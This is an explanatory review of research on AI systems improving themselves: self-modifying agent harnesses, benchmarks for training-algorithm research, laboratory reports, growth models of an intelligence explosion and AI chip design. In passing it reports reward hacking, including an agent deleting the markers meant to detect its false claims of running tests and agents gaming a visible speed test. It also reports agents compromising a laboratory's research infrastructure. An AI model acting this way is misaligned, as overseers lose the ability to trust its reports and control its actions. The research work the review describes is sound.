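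An agent that people select by its score may also learn to raise the score without doing the work. The Decoder reported that the Darwin Gödel Machine, in an experiment where it was supposed to stop falsely claiming that it had run tests, sometimes removed the markers that researchers used to detect such claims. Srikanth and colleagues had each version of AIDE² speed up routines for graphics chips, using a speed test that it could see. They then put the routines into programs that train real neural networks to check whether they were still faster. The rate of score-gaming fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the final one, although nobody had selected for this.

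The test had only 38 cases, so the rates correspond to about 21 and 12 cases. The human-engineered agent's 39% is about 15 cases, which is too close to 12 to establish a difference. Selecting versions on a private grade plausibly explains the fall, because a trick that raises only the public score doesn't help a version survive.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, measured how far gains spread by using games, where they could control the difficulty. Three kinds of self-improving agent each practised on six games, which gives 18 combinations. The number that improved fell as the test moved further from the practice:

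- 16 improved on new instances of the same game at the same difficulty
- 14 improved on harder instances of the same game
- 9 improved on a different game that relies on the same main ability

In eight of the 18 combinations, the agent also did worse when it replayed earlier tasks. Transfer could depend on direction, as practice on the game Hero helped all three agents at the game Sweepmine, but practice on Sweepmine made all three slightly worse at Hero. Some of these changes are small, and two of the games had only five test tasks each. The overall pattern still suggests that gains usually carry over to closely related tasks but become unreliable beyond them.

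### Scoring a general system

Karnofsky asked in 2011 how a program could tell which changes to its own code raised *G*, its ability averaged over every domain. None of these experiments resolves this question. Each replaces *G* with something a computer can check, and that choice affects what kind of agent results.

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let an agent rewrite its harness and train its own weights. Each new version took over the work of making the next. In most experiments, the agent received only a broad goal, such as better knowledge, or no particular goal. The control program accepted any new version that was valid and could run. The researchers measured the agent's abilities separately and did not use those scores to accept or reject changes.

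The agent started with the model Qwen3.8-27B and a minimal harness. In the run that aimed for better knowledge, its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 82% to 85% and then to 88%. The final version's other scores changed as well:

| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 82.0% | 88.0% | +6.0 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 53.3% | 66.7% | +13.4 |
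| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 65.2% | 53.0% | −12.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 12.4% | 5.6% | −6.8 |

With equal weights, the four score changes average to a gain of 0.1 points, so by that measure the agent is about as good as it was before. A user who wants a reference work would find it much improved, but one who wants help with science would prefer the old version. AIME 2026 has only 30 problems, so the mathematics gain amounts to four more correct answers and could be partly luck. The falls are harder to dismiss. Qu and colleagues report 12 runs without benchmark feedback, eight of them with a stronger outside model making the changes, and every run lowered at least one of the four scores, though some of the losses were tiny.

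How well an average of test results measures an agent's ability depends on the choice of tests and weights. A rule that accepted a change only if no score fell would prevent gains on some tests from offsetting losses on others, but it would also reject many good changes because test scores are noisy. If a change leaves ability exactly as it was, the chance that none of ten measured scores falls is only about one in a thousand, assuming the errors are independent and ties are rare.

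Having a language model judge an agent's code is cheaper than running the agent on benchmark tasks. Fu and colleagues had a model compare the code of two versions, without seeing any benchmark tasks or results, and pick the one that looked better. Each comparison cost about four cents, and the results determined which versions to develop and test first. Starting from the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent, their system reached 35.1% on Polyglot within 30 steps, and three repeat runs gave between 32.0% and 35.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7% after 80 steps.

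In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues, in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), went further and removed task scores from the loop altogether. Their system, ELITE, works like this:

1. A language model reads the agent's code and lists several specific weaknesses, with a proposed remedy for each.
2. It builds each remedy separately, always starting from the same parent.
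3. Automatic checks discard versions that do not load or that lack a required part.
4. The model reads the surviving versions and decides which remedies overlap, conflict or work well together.
5. It writes a compatible selection into one new agent.
6. Stricter checks confirm that this agent can call its tools and run from start to finish. If it fails, the parent stays in place.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, the agent improved from 60.0% to 85.6% with ELITE. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the related Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3%, but both used task scores to guide them. These three results are too close to rank on only 60 tasks. ELITE finished 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, performance fell sharply.

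This is the best evidence so far against the idea that self-improvement needs a score at every step. A programmer can often tell without running a benchmark that a tool is badly designed, and evidently a good model can too. But developers train such models on many programming tasks with automatic tests, so ELITE may work because earlier scoring has taught the model what good code looks like. It is much less clear that a model could recognise an improvement in a field where nobody could score its training.

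Agents can also go wrong when they judge their own work. When Wang and colleagues withheld the test results on Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 rewrote its harness based on its own assessment of its attempts, and its score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. *Harness²* (2026) also describes improving a harness without correct answers, by comparing attempts and carrying useful experience from one task to the next. Whether that works probably depends on how well the model can spot its own mistakes.

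| System | What decides which changes survive | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Whether the agent can still edit code, and its score on coding tasks | Everything apart from coding |
| AIDE² | Average private grade on three kinds of AI research task | Research whose results have no quick numerical score |
| RSI-Env | Whether the new version is valid and runs | Whether it is any better |
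| ELITE | Whether the new version runs, and a model's reading of its code | Faults that appear only on real tasks |

People chose every entry in the middle column, and the agents in these systems could not change them. In the RSI-Env runs without benchmark feedback, the agent making the changes still had to find its own evidence that a change had helped, and when it had no particular goal, it also had to choose what to improve. Every final version from these 12 runs did worse on at least one of the four tests.

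### Whether better agents are better improvers

Rewriting a harness is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming might get better at rewriting itself. Zhang and colleagues designed the Darwin Gödel Machine on that assumption. Sakana AI was involved in the work, and its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, treats the higher coding scores as showing that the system had become better at improving itself.

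One comparison supports the idea that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving themselves. Progress soon slowed when the original agent wrote all the changes, even after its descendants had improved. But *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between how well an agent scores on coding tasks and how much its later versions improve. That system therefore chooses which agents to build on by how well their descendants perform. If the mismatch is common, a coding score is a poor measure of skill at self-improvement, even though both involve writing code.

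The assumption is weaker still outside programming, because learning to review papers does not teach an agent to edit software. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) made the improver itself modifiable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The tasks, the evaluator and the method of choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

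The system worked on two unrelated jobs at once. It predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper, and it wrote a reward function, the formula that scores a learning system's performance, for a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, the hyperagents correctly predicted the conference's decisions on 71% of held-out papers. When the meta agent could not change, the typical result was zero.

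The first agent scored zero, even though guessing would get about half of such decisions right, because it did not give its answers in the required format. The fixed meta agent usually failed to correct this, so part of the hyperagents' gain came from solving a simple formatting problem. The hyperagents did eventually score higher than an existing hand-made reviewing agent, which scored 63%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the improvers most directly by moving hyperagents from these runs to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the meta agents, let each one produce up to 50 new task agents, and then measured how far the best of these exceeded the starting agent's accuracy, which was zero in each case.

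| What came from the earlier runs | Typical gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 0.000 to 0.130 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 | 0.000 to 0.560 |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The benefit clearly came from the meta agent. It had created a record of each version's score and a memory of which changes had helped, and both are useful for any task. This is good evidence that an agent can get better at making improvements, at least when it starts out very bad at it.

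In a longer experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds. Hyperagents with earlier experience reached an accuracy of 0.640, and those that started afresh reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experience seems to have helped early on, but the others mostly caught up. On Polyglot, hyperagents reached 26.7%, no better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine with its fixed method of proposing changes, although the hyperagents also started from a lower score. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

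AIDE² offers a harder test because its improver was already good at the start. Throughout the 8-day run, the outer loop used Weco's human-engineered agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, to rewrite research agents that ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. This agent improved the research agents over many rounds, but the run did not test whether an improved agent would be better at rewriting.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore carried out an "ignition test". They put the version that AIDE² had accepted at step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and left the human-engineered agent in charge for three other runs. All six runs began by rewriting the same research agent.

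The average final grade was 0.780 when the self-improved agent drove the loop and 0.782 when the human-engineered one did. The self-improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40, but with only three runs this could be a real advantage or chance. Srikanth and colleagues write that "we find these results to be inconclusive." They point out that chance affects both each research agent's search and how the system grades the result. A single lucky grade can make a worse agent the starting point for everything that follows. They judged the additional runs needed for a firm answer prohibitively expensive.

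The version from step 47 had scored at least as well as the human-engineered agent on all four held-out benchmarks, and clearly better on ALE-Bench. If skill at research carried over fully to improving research agents, this version should have had some advantage in the outer loop. Six runs are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

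## How far AI systems now build their successors

An agent that rewrites its own harness still runs on a model that people trained. To build its successor without help, it would also have to choose what the next model should be good at, find a better way to train it and carry out the training. AI systems now do most of the coding at the leading laboratories and a growing share of the experiments. People still choose most of the research problems, and agents remain unreliable at improving training methods.

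### Rewriting a training algorithm

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on improving training algorithms, the work from which Chi, Li and colleagues expect most compounding to come. They argue that faster code eventually reaches the limit of the chip it runs on, and that the stock of human text is finite. A better training algorithm, however, helps every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent.

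The paper collects ten research repositories, each with a working algorithm of a different kind. One trains a small language model to write programs. Another uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A third removes 70% of a language model's weights while trying to keep its performance. Every task follows the same procedure.

1. An agent has four hours on one graphics chip to read the code and change it. It can run a quick test of its ideas as often as it likes.
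2. The agent stops, and only its source code goes forward. Any model it trained along the way is lost.
3. The new code runs from a clean start for up to 12 hours.
4. An evaluator that the agent could not use scores the resulting model. The original code goes through the same procedure for comparison.

On some tasks the quick test uses part of the evaluator's data, so the evaluation isn't always strictly held out. But no agent could find out its final score in advance.

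The ten tasks have different measures, so Chi and colleagues convert each result to a common scale. A model that has learned nothing useful scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1, and the best value the measure can take scores 1.0. For any result better than the original,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × *d*

where *d* is the fraction of the distance from the original result to the optimum that the agent has covered. The weight-removal task uses perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. The original algorithm gives a perplexity of 53.4, and the optimum is 1. Distances are in logarithms, so an agent that reaches 16.2 has covered

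*d* = (ln 53.4 − ln 16.2) / (ln 53.4 − ln 1) = 1.19 / 3.98 ≈ 0.30

and scores 0.37.

Six models, at various levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts, with a mean score of 0.166. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, which is about a sixth of the distance to the optimum. In 124 attempts the agent made the repository worse, and 19 of those produced no usable model.

Chi and colleagues also used a language model to classify what each submission changed. Of the 263 with a change it could classify, 141 did not alter how the trained model learns, but adjusted settings such as the length of training, the learning rate or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed the objective, the update rule, the training signal or the data, and their mean score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger models made such changes more often, so some of that difference comes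 from the models rather than the changes. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions that changed how the model learns from 8% to 64%, and the mean score from 0.094 to 0.196.

The largest gains came on Sokoban, where the original algorithm produced a model that solved 17% of the test puzzles. In five attempts, agents reached 100% by dropping reinforcement learning. They generated many puzzles, labelled every step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. This method works only where a program can already find the best move, so it is of little use for training the next general agent. The best configuration of Opus 5 averaged 0.288 on all ten tasks and 0.209 without Sokoban.

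### Whether the optimum is a fair yardstick

On several tasks, no algorithm could score 1.0. In one, which involves removing weights from a language model, that score would require a perplexity of 1, meaning that the model predicted every word of the test text with certainty. No text is that predictable. The model had a perplexity of about 11 before any weights were removed. The best attempts got it back down to 13.0, recovering nearly nine-tenths of what the original algorithm had lost, but scored only 0.42. In another task, agents combine 72 image classifiers into one. A score of 1.0 would require 100% accuracy, which nobody would expect from any combination of those classifiers. The original average is right on 68.6% of test images, and the best attempt reached 70.1%, for a score of 0.143.

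The distance to the optimum is therefore a poor measure of how good agents are at research. It is fairer to compare their results with the original code, which agents matched or beat in 57% of attempts. A comparison with human researchers given the same four hours would be more useful, but Chi and colleagues did not include one. Researchers use the original algorithms in practice, and many people might fail to beat them in four hours.

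The results show that the agents of mid-2026 could not reliably improve a training algorithm, even with a quick test to guide them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two weeks after the benchmark came out, so it was not among the six tested.

### Code and experiments

AI companies' own figures cover much more of the work, but the companies choose what to publish. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also reports that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

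Lines of code are a bad measure of progress. A long program may do no more than a short one, and people build things they would otherwise have done without when code is easy to produce. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it polled 130 research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. The company suspects this is also too high, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

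Even an accurate count of useful code would overstate the effect on AI progress. If writing code is 40% of the work of making a new model and becomes instantaneous, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of only about 1.7 times (1/0.6). Review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic because people can no longer check code as quickly as Claude writes it. Claude now also reviews every proposed change, and the company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

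Clearer evidence comes from a controlled test that Anthropic runs each time it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results mean that Claude has become far better than people at work in which someone else has set the goal and a computer can score every attempt. AlphaEvolve succeeded under the same conditions. The figure of 52 depends on how slow the starting code was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

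OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model that July, improved the software that runs it. Sol rewrote the kernels that do its calculations, which, together with other work on kernels, cut the cost of running OpenAI's models by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its draft model, a small network that guesses several words ahead so that the large one can check them all at once. The new draft model made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Such gains feed back into research, because a 20% cut in cost buys 25% more work from agents for the same money, but Chi and colleagues expect gains of this kind to run out.

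Sol has also carried out part of another model's training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a loosely worded request, and that Sol found the training settings, picked the chips, started the run and checked that it was working. An OpenAI employee later said that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own training, so the job was to adapt them. He estimated that this would have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks. Sol therefore saved them time, but Luna is smaller and weaker than Sol, and people had worked out the training recipe. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising GPT-6 Astra's training, which it had not done before.

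OpenAI tests each leading model's ability to speed up AI research. One test consists of 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78.05% for Astra, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. This is below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" self-improvement capability under its safety framework.

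In another test, the model must cut the time needed to train a small language model to a given quality. The best human solution cuts it by 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. Astra did better than Sol, but OpenAI cautions that success on such a small model does not show that a system can design and run the pretraining of a leading one.

OpenAI found weaknesses in Sol that resemble those seen in AI4AI-Bench. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported that Sol, given five hours to turn a pretrained model into a useful one, often fell back on a few familiar strategies. With more reasoning effort, it sometimes focused so narrowly on the test that its results got worse. METR judged that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

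### Choosing what to try

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. Its staff found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher went in an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude models only the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

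The sample favours the models, because it contains only moments when a person chose badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been a good one, the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong at one decision in five, Mythos Preview would have the better idea at about

0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20% ≈ 29%

of all decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative, since every model faced the same 129 moments.

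In another experiment, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model performs only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it performs as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000.

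However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. As with GNoME's crystals, the score was an imperfect measure of what the researchers wanted.

OpenAI's figures suggest a similar division of labour. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agents' time for every working day of their own. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and they had needed someone to step in at least once on more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

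*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent figure from Anthropic. The joint article, whose authors include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A person still supplies the goal for that work, and the rest needs closer supervision.

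Anthropic suggests that judgement may matter less than it seems, because ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The company thinks Claude excels at this kind of work. AI4AI-Bench gives some grounds for doubt, because the agents that only adjusted an existing method scored 0.126 on average, barely above the 0.1 for leaving the code alone. But the benchmark allows only four hours on one chip, which leaves no room for the scaling up Anthropic describes.

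### Whether the gains compound

Karnofsky and Tallinn never settled whether one round of self-improvement would make the next one larger. Economists have a simple way to frame the question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much a fixed set of chips can accomplish with the best known methods. Its proportional growth rate is

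growth rate of *S* = *c* *R*^*λ* *S*^(−*β*)

where *R* is the amount of research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder new improvements become as researchers use up the easy ones.

If people do all the research and their number stays the same, *R* is constant and growth slows as *S* rises. Industries from farming to semiconductors have in fact needed ever more research to keep growing steadily. Now suppose that AI does all of it, on a fixed set of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* = *kS* for some constant *k*, and

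growth rate of *S* = *c* (*kS*)^*λ* *S*^(−*β*) = *c* *k*^*λ* *S*^(*λ* − *β*)

Growth now accelerates only if *λ* is greater than *β*. Each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ* − *β*), and so divides the time to the next doubling by the same number.

Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This gives a realistic starting pace of one doubling in training efficiency about every nine months, though the computing power needed to run a model may fall at a different rate. Suppose that AI takes over all research when training efficiency is doubling at this pace, and that *λ* is 0.6.

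| | *β* = 0.4 | *β* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate with each doubling | +15% | −13% |
| First doubling | 9 months | 9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 5.2 months | 15.7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.6 months | 31.3 months |
| All ten doublings | 4.3 years | 15.1 years |

At a constant pace, ten doublings would take seven and a half years. With *β* at 0.4, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than six years, which is impossible, so some limit that the formula leaves out would have to slow progress. One possible limit is the length of a training run, which is now often three months or more. With *β* at 0.8, progress slows down year by year even though research is fully automatic. Under this formula, replacing every researcher with a machine therefore doesn't guarantee Good's intelligence explosion, because the problems can get harder faster than the machine improves.

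### What the estimates say

Researchers call the ratio *λ*/*β* the returns to research effort, and growth accelerates after full automation if it is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, based on past progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, are between 1.2 and 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

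The ratio alone doesn't determine the speed. In the table, the case with *β* at 0.4 has a ratio of 1.5, well within the estimated range, but its growth rate takes more than four years to quadruple. It is also uncertain whether the true ratio is above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill stress that their ranges include values above and below 1 and that their data on research effort and its results are very imperfect. The simple formula also leaves out computing power, which was growing fast when past improvements in algorithms were made.

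Other forecasts rest on weaker evidence. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a detailed forecast from 2025, objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would make crude guesses look like evidence. Much of this literature deserves the same criticism. Better mathematics can't fix the problem, because only the laboratories know how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their spending between people and computing, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

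These estimates are for a future in which AI does all the research. Today people still do part of the work, so better software raises *R* less than proportionally. If *R* grows as *S*^*φ*, with *φ* below 1, growth accelerates only when *φλ* is greater than *β*. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, *φ* would have to be above two-thirds. A laboratory whose *λ* and *β* would produce runaway growth under full automation could therefore see no such growth while its staff remain a bottleneck.

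Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. In their model, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual effect at the laboratories has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. Because these gains compound, a ten-point rise would multiply productivity by 2.4 at 9% a point and by 4.0 at 15%.

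They call this a rough calculation. It relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which may be inflated, so the true figure could be lower than 9%. But they find ample evidence that the figure has been rising, and Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. No smaller-scale experiment has settled the matter either, since the AIDE² test of whether a better agent is also better at making improvements was inconclusive.

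### Improvement without breadth

For the loop to accelerate, AI systems only have to improve at finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability, distinct from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An agent can quickly test a change to training code and measure whether it helped, but Chan and colleagues point out that progress in biology may have to wait for slower and noisier experiments. A system might therefore improve very quickly at building AI but much more slowly in its knowledge of medicine.

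A program that improves only its skill at AI research needs a much simpler score than one covering every domain, which weakens Karnofsky's argument that self-improvement requires such a broad score. Whether such a program would become general depends on how far its research skill carries over to other work. The harness experiments suggest that gains become unreliable outside closely related tasks.

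### People with tools, or an agent alone

All the gains the laboratories report come from people and AI systems working together, much as Drexler expected. This form of self-improvement was not very hard to start. Laboratories trained models to write code for paying customers and then used the same models in their own work.

Partial automation may also be enough to speed up AI development a great deal. Anthropic considers a future in which Claude never acquires good research judgement and people spend most of their time setting directions, which is a small part of the work today. If that part were 5% of the present work and AI did the rest instantly, the same staff could get through 20 times as much. An agent working alone would remove that limit, but a laboratory would have most of the benefit before it had one.

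To work alone, an agent would also have to choose research directions, which is the hardest part to test, and be far more reliable. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while staff tightened the controls. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028.

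## Redesigning and making its own hardware

Every agent described so far runs on chips that people designed, manufactured and installed, and OpenAI's automated researcher will too, if it arrives. Better software can get more out of those chips, but it cannot add more. A system that improved its own hardware would need new chips. That could be a new kind of difficulty, or it could be another design task with slower results.

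"Improving its own hardware" can mean altering the machine a system runs on, much as a coding agent edits its own harness, or designing chips for later systems. Tallinn's scenarios for an oracle did not separate the two, but nearly all the evidence concerns AI that helps people design later chips.

### From a specification to a working chip

Engineers begin with the architecture. They decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory to put beside them and how data will move between them. This takes months and depends on a guess about what software people will run when the chip goes on sale.

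Logic design turns the architecture into code in a hardware language such as Verilog, which specifies what each part of the circuit does at every tick of the clock. The code looks like a computer program, except that all its parts operate at once. Meanwhile, other engineers verify the design by simulating it on test programs and comparing the results with a trusted model. The two stages often take a year or more. Krishna, Krishna and Chin explain in *Design Conductor* (2026) that verification can take over half of total spending because a single manufacturing attempt can cost tens of millions of dollars and nobody can patch a finished circuit like a program.

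In physical layout, software converts the code into transistors, decides where each group of them goes and draws the wires. Every signal has to arrive within one tick of the clock, and when one doesn't, engineers may have to go back and change the logic. After some months they send the factory a file with the shapes for each layer of the chip, a step called tape-out.

The factory builds the circuit on a disc of silicon, layer by layer, by depositing material, printing a pattern with light and etching. A leading-edge chip takes many hundreds of steps and about three months or longer. Packaging adds some weeks, in which machines cut up the disc, connect the chips to their memory and test them.

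Krishna and colleagues estimate that the whole process of developing a chip takes 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million for a leading-edge chip. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years for the work before tape-out alone.

By 2026 engineers were using AI in every stage of chip design. The survey *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) covers programs that write Verilog code, estimate power use and arrange components. Synopsys, a major supplier of chip-design software, announced a platform of seven specialised agents in September 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Factories also use machine learning, for instance to find defects, but the physical steps of manufacturing take about as long whether people or AI designed the chip.

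### A circuit that suited one piece of silicon

A program can get fast feedback from real hardware if it can rewire that hardware. Software can change the logic and connections of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a type of chip, within seconds. Thompson (1996) used an FPGA to evolve a circuit in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, testing every candidate on the chip itself instead of in a simulator.

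The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. An ordinary computer kept a population of 50 configurations for a corner of the chip with 100 logic cells. It loaded each one, played five seconds of tones and scored the configuration by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The computer then combined and varied the best configurations and repeated the process. After about 5,000 generations, or 250,000 tests, the output was almost perfect. At five seconds each, the tests take about two weeks.

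Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) points out that the circuit had no clock and no external components. An engineer would normally time the tone against a clock, because logic cells react in billionths of a second and the tones repeat thousands of times more slowly. Several cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They presumably influenced their neighbours through some physical side effect that a digital simulator would have left out.

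This is also why the circuit did not transfer well. The score measured its performance on one patch of silicon over a narrow range of temperatures, so evolution exploited the particular behavior of that patch. When Thompson loaded the same configuration into another part of the same chip, its performance dropped, and about 100 more generations there restored it. The circuit was also reliable only over the range of about ten degrees in which it had evolved.

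Engineers avoid the problem by treating every signal as a 0 or a 1 and ignoring everything in between. This sacrifices some efficiency but lets one design work on millions of chips. Testing candidates on several chips at several temperatures, as Thompson did in later work, also makes evolved circuits more dependable. An agent that tuned its own chip as Thompson originally did might find improvements that no engineer would, but a copy of the agent on another chip could not rely on them.

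### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip, the specialised system that Google uses to arrange the parts of its chips, works on physical layout. It places a chip's large components, mostly blocks of memory, one at a time, and receives a reward when it has placed them all:

reward = −(*W* + *λC* + *γD*)

*W* is the estimated total wire length, *C* measures how crowded the wires are, *D* measures how densely the components are packed, and *λ* and *γ* are weights. AlphaChip learns from many attempts and applies what it learns on one chip to the next. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the preprint that preceded Google's 2021 article in *Nature*, reported layouts "superior or comparable to human experts".

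Other researchers doubted that the learning was responsible. In their tests, simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that learns nothing between chips, gave better layouts than AlphaChip with less computation. Annealing makes small random changes to a layout and keeps every change that improves its score. It also keeps a change that worsens the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), so that it can escape from a mediocre layout, and it gradually lowers *T* until it accepts only improvements.

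Google replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not run its method properly because they had skipped the training on earlier chips, used much less computing power and stopped too soon. The revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) answers part of this objection. Its tests included the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, and annealing still beat it by a statistically significant margin. Annealing also did better on a design with 532 large components, in a fraction of the time. Google's remaining evidence is that it uses AlphaChip in production, which outsiders cannot check because the circuits are secret.

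The dispute matters a good deal for claims about reinforcement learning but much less for whether a machine could redesign its hardware. Whichever side is right, a program can search for a good layout without a person choosing each position, because a computer can score the candidates. The score is a stand-in for the speed, power use and area of the finished layout, which take far longer to calculate.

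### Agents that design processors

Arranging components is a small part of hardware design, and since 2025 language-model agents have attempted the rest. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025) describes an agent that wrote and tested several simple processors, with a human architect helping to debug them.

Design Conductor, an agent from the start-up Verkor, went further in March 2026. Given a 219-word description of a small processor, it produced complete layouts of several versions in 12 hours. It wrote the logic, compared its behaviour with a standard simulator and traced each mismatch to its source. In one case the processor was executing instructions that a jump should have skipped. The agent then revised the circuit until timing software reported a clock rate of 1.48 GHz, slightly below the 1.6 GHz specified in the description. Krishna and colleagues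 rate the result as roughly equal to a cheap laptop processor from 2011.

Nobody has manufactured that processor, and its layout follows design rules that academics devised for research and no factory uses. The underlying models also made mistakes that an experienced designer would avoid. They sometimes treated Verilog as if its lines ran one after another, and in one case the agent concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster. The agent corrected these errors using timing reports, which took extra computing. But the reports could not make up for omissions in the request. When the description set no limit on clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues expect experienced architects to remain essential, though they think teams with such agents could reach tape-out on the most complex chips in three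 to six months. *CHIA* (2026) cites a second Verkor project, in which the agent built an accelerator for running AI models in 80 hours.

In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) of the University of Tokyo gave agents real hardware to test on. People set the goals, suggested directions and approved the work, and the agents did the detailed design. One change was meant to improve the processor's guesses about which instructions come next. It saved time in a test of 10 iterations, but made the processor almost 10% slower over 8,000 iterations on an FPGA. The agents found that the part that decides when to delay loading data had got stuck at iteration 238 in a state that delayed loads unnecessarily, and they fixed it.

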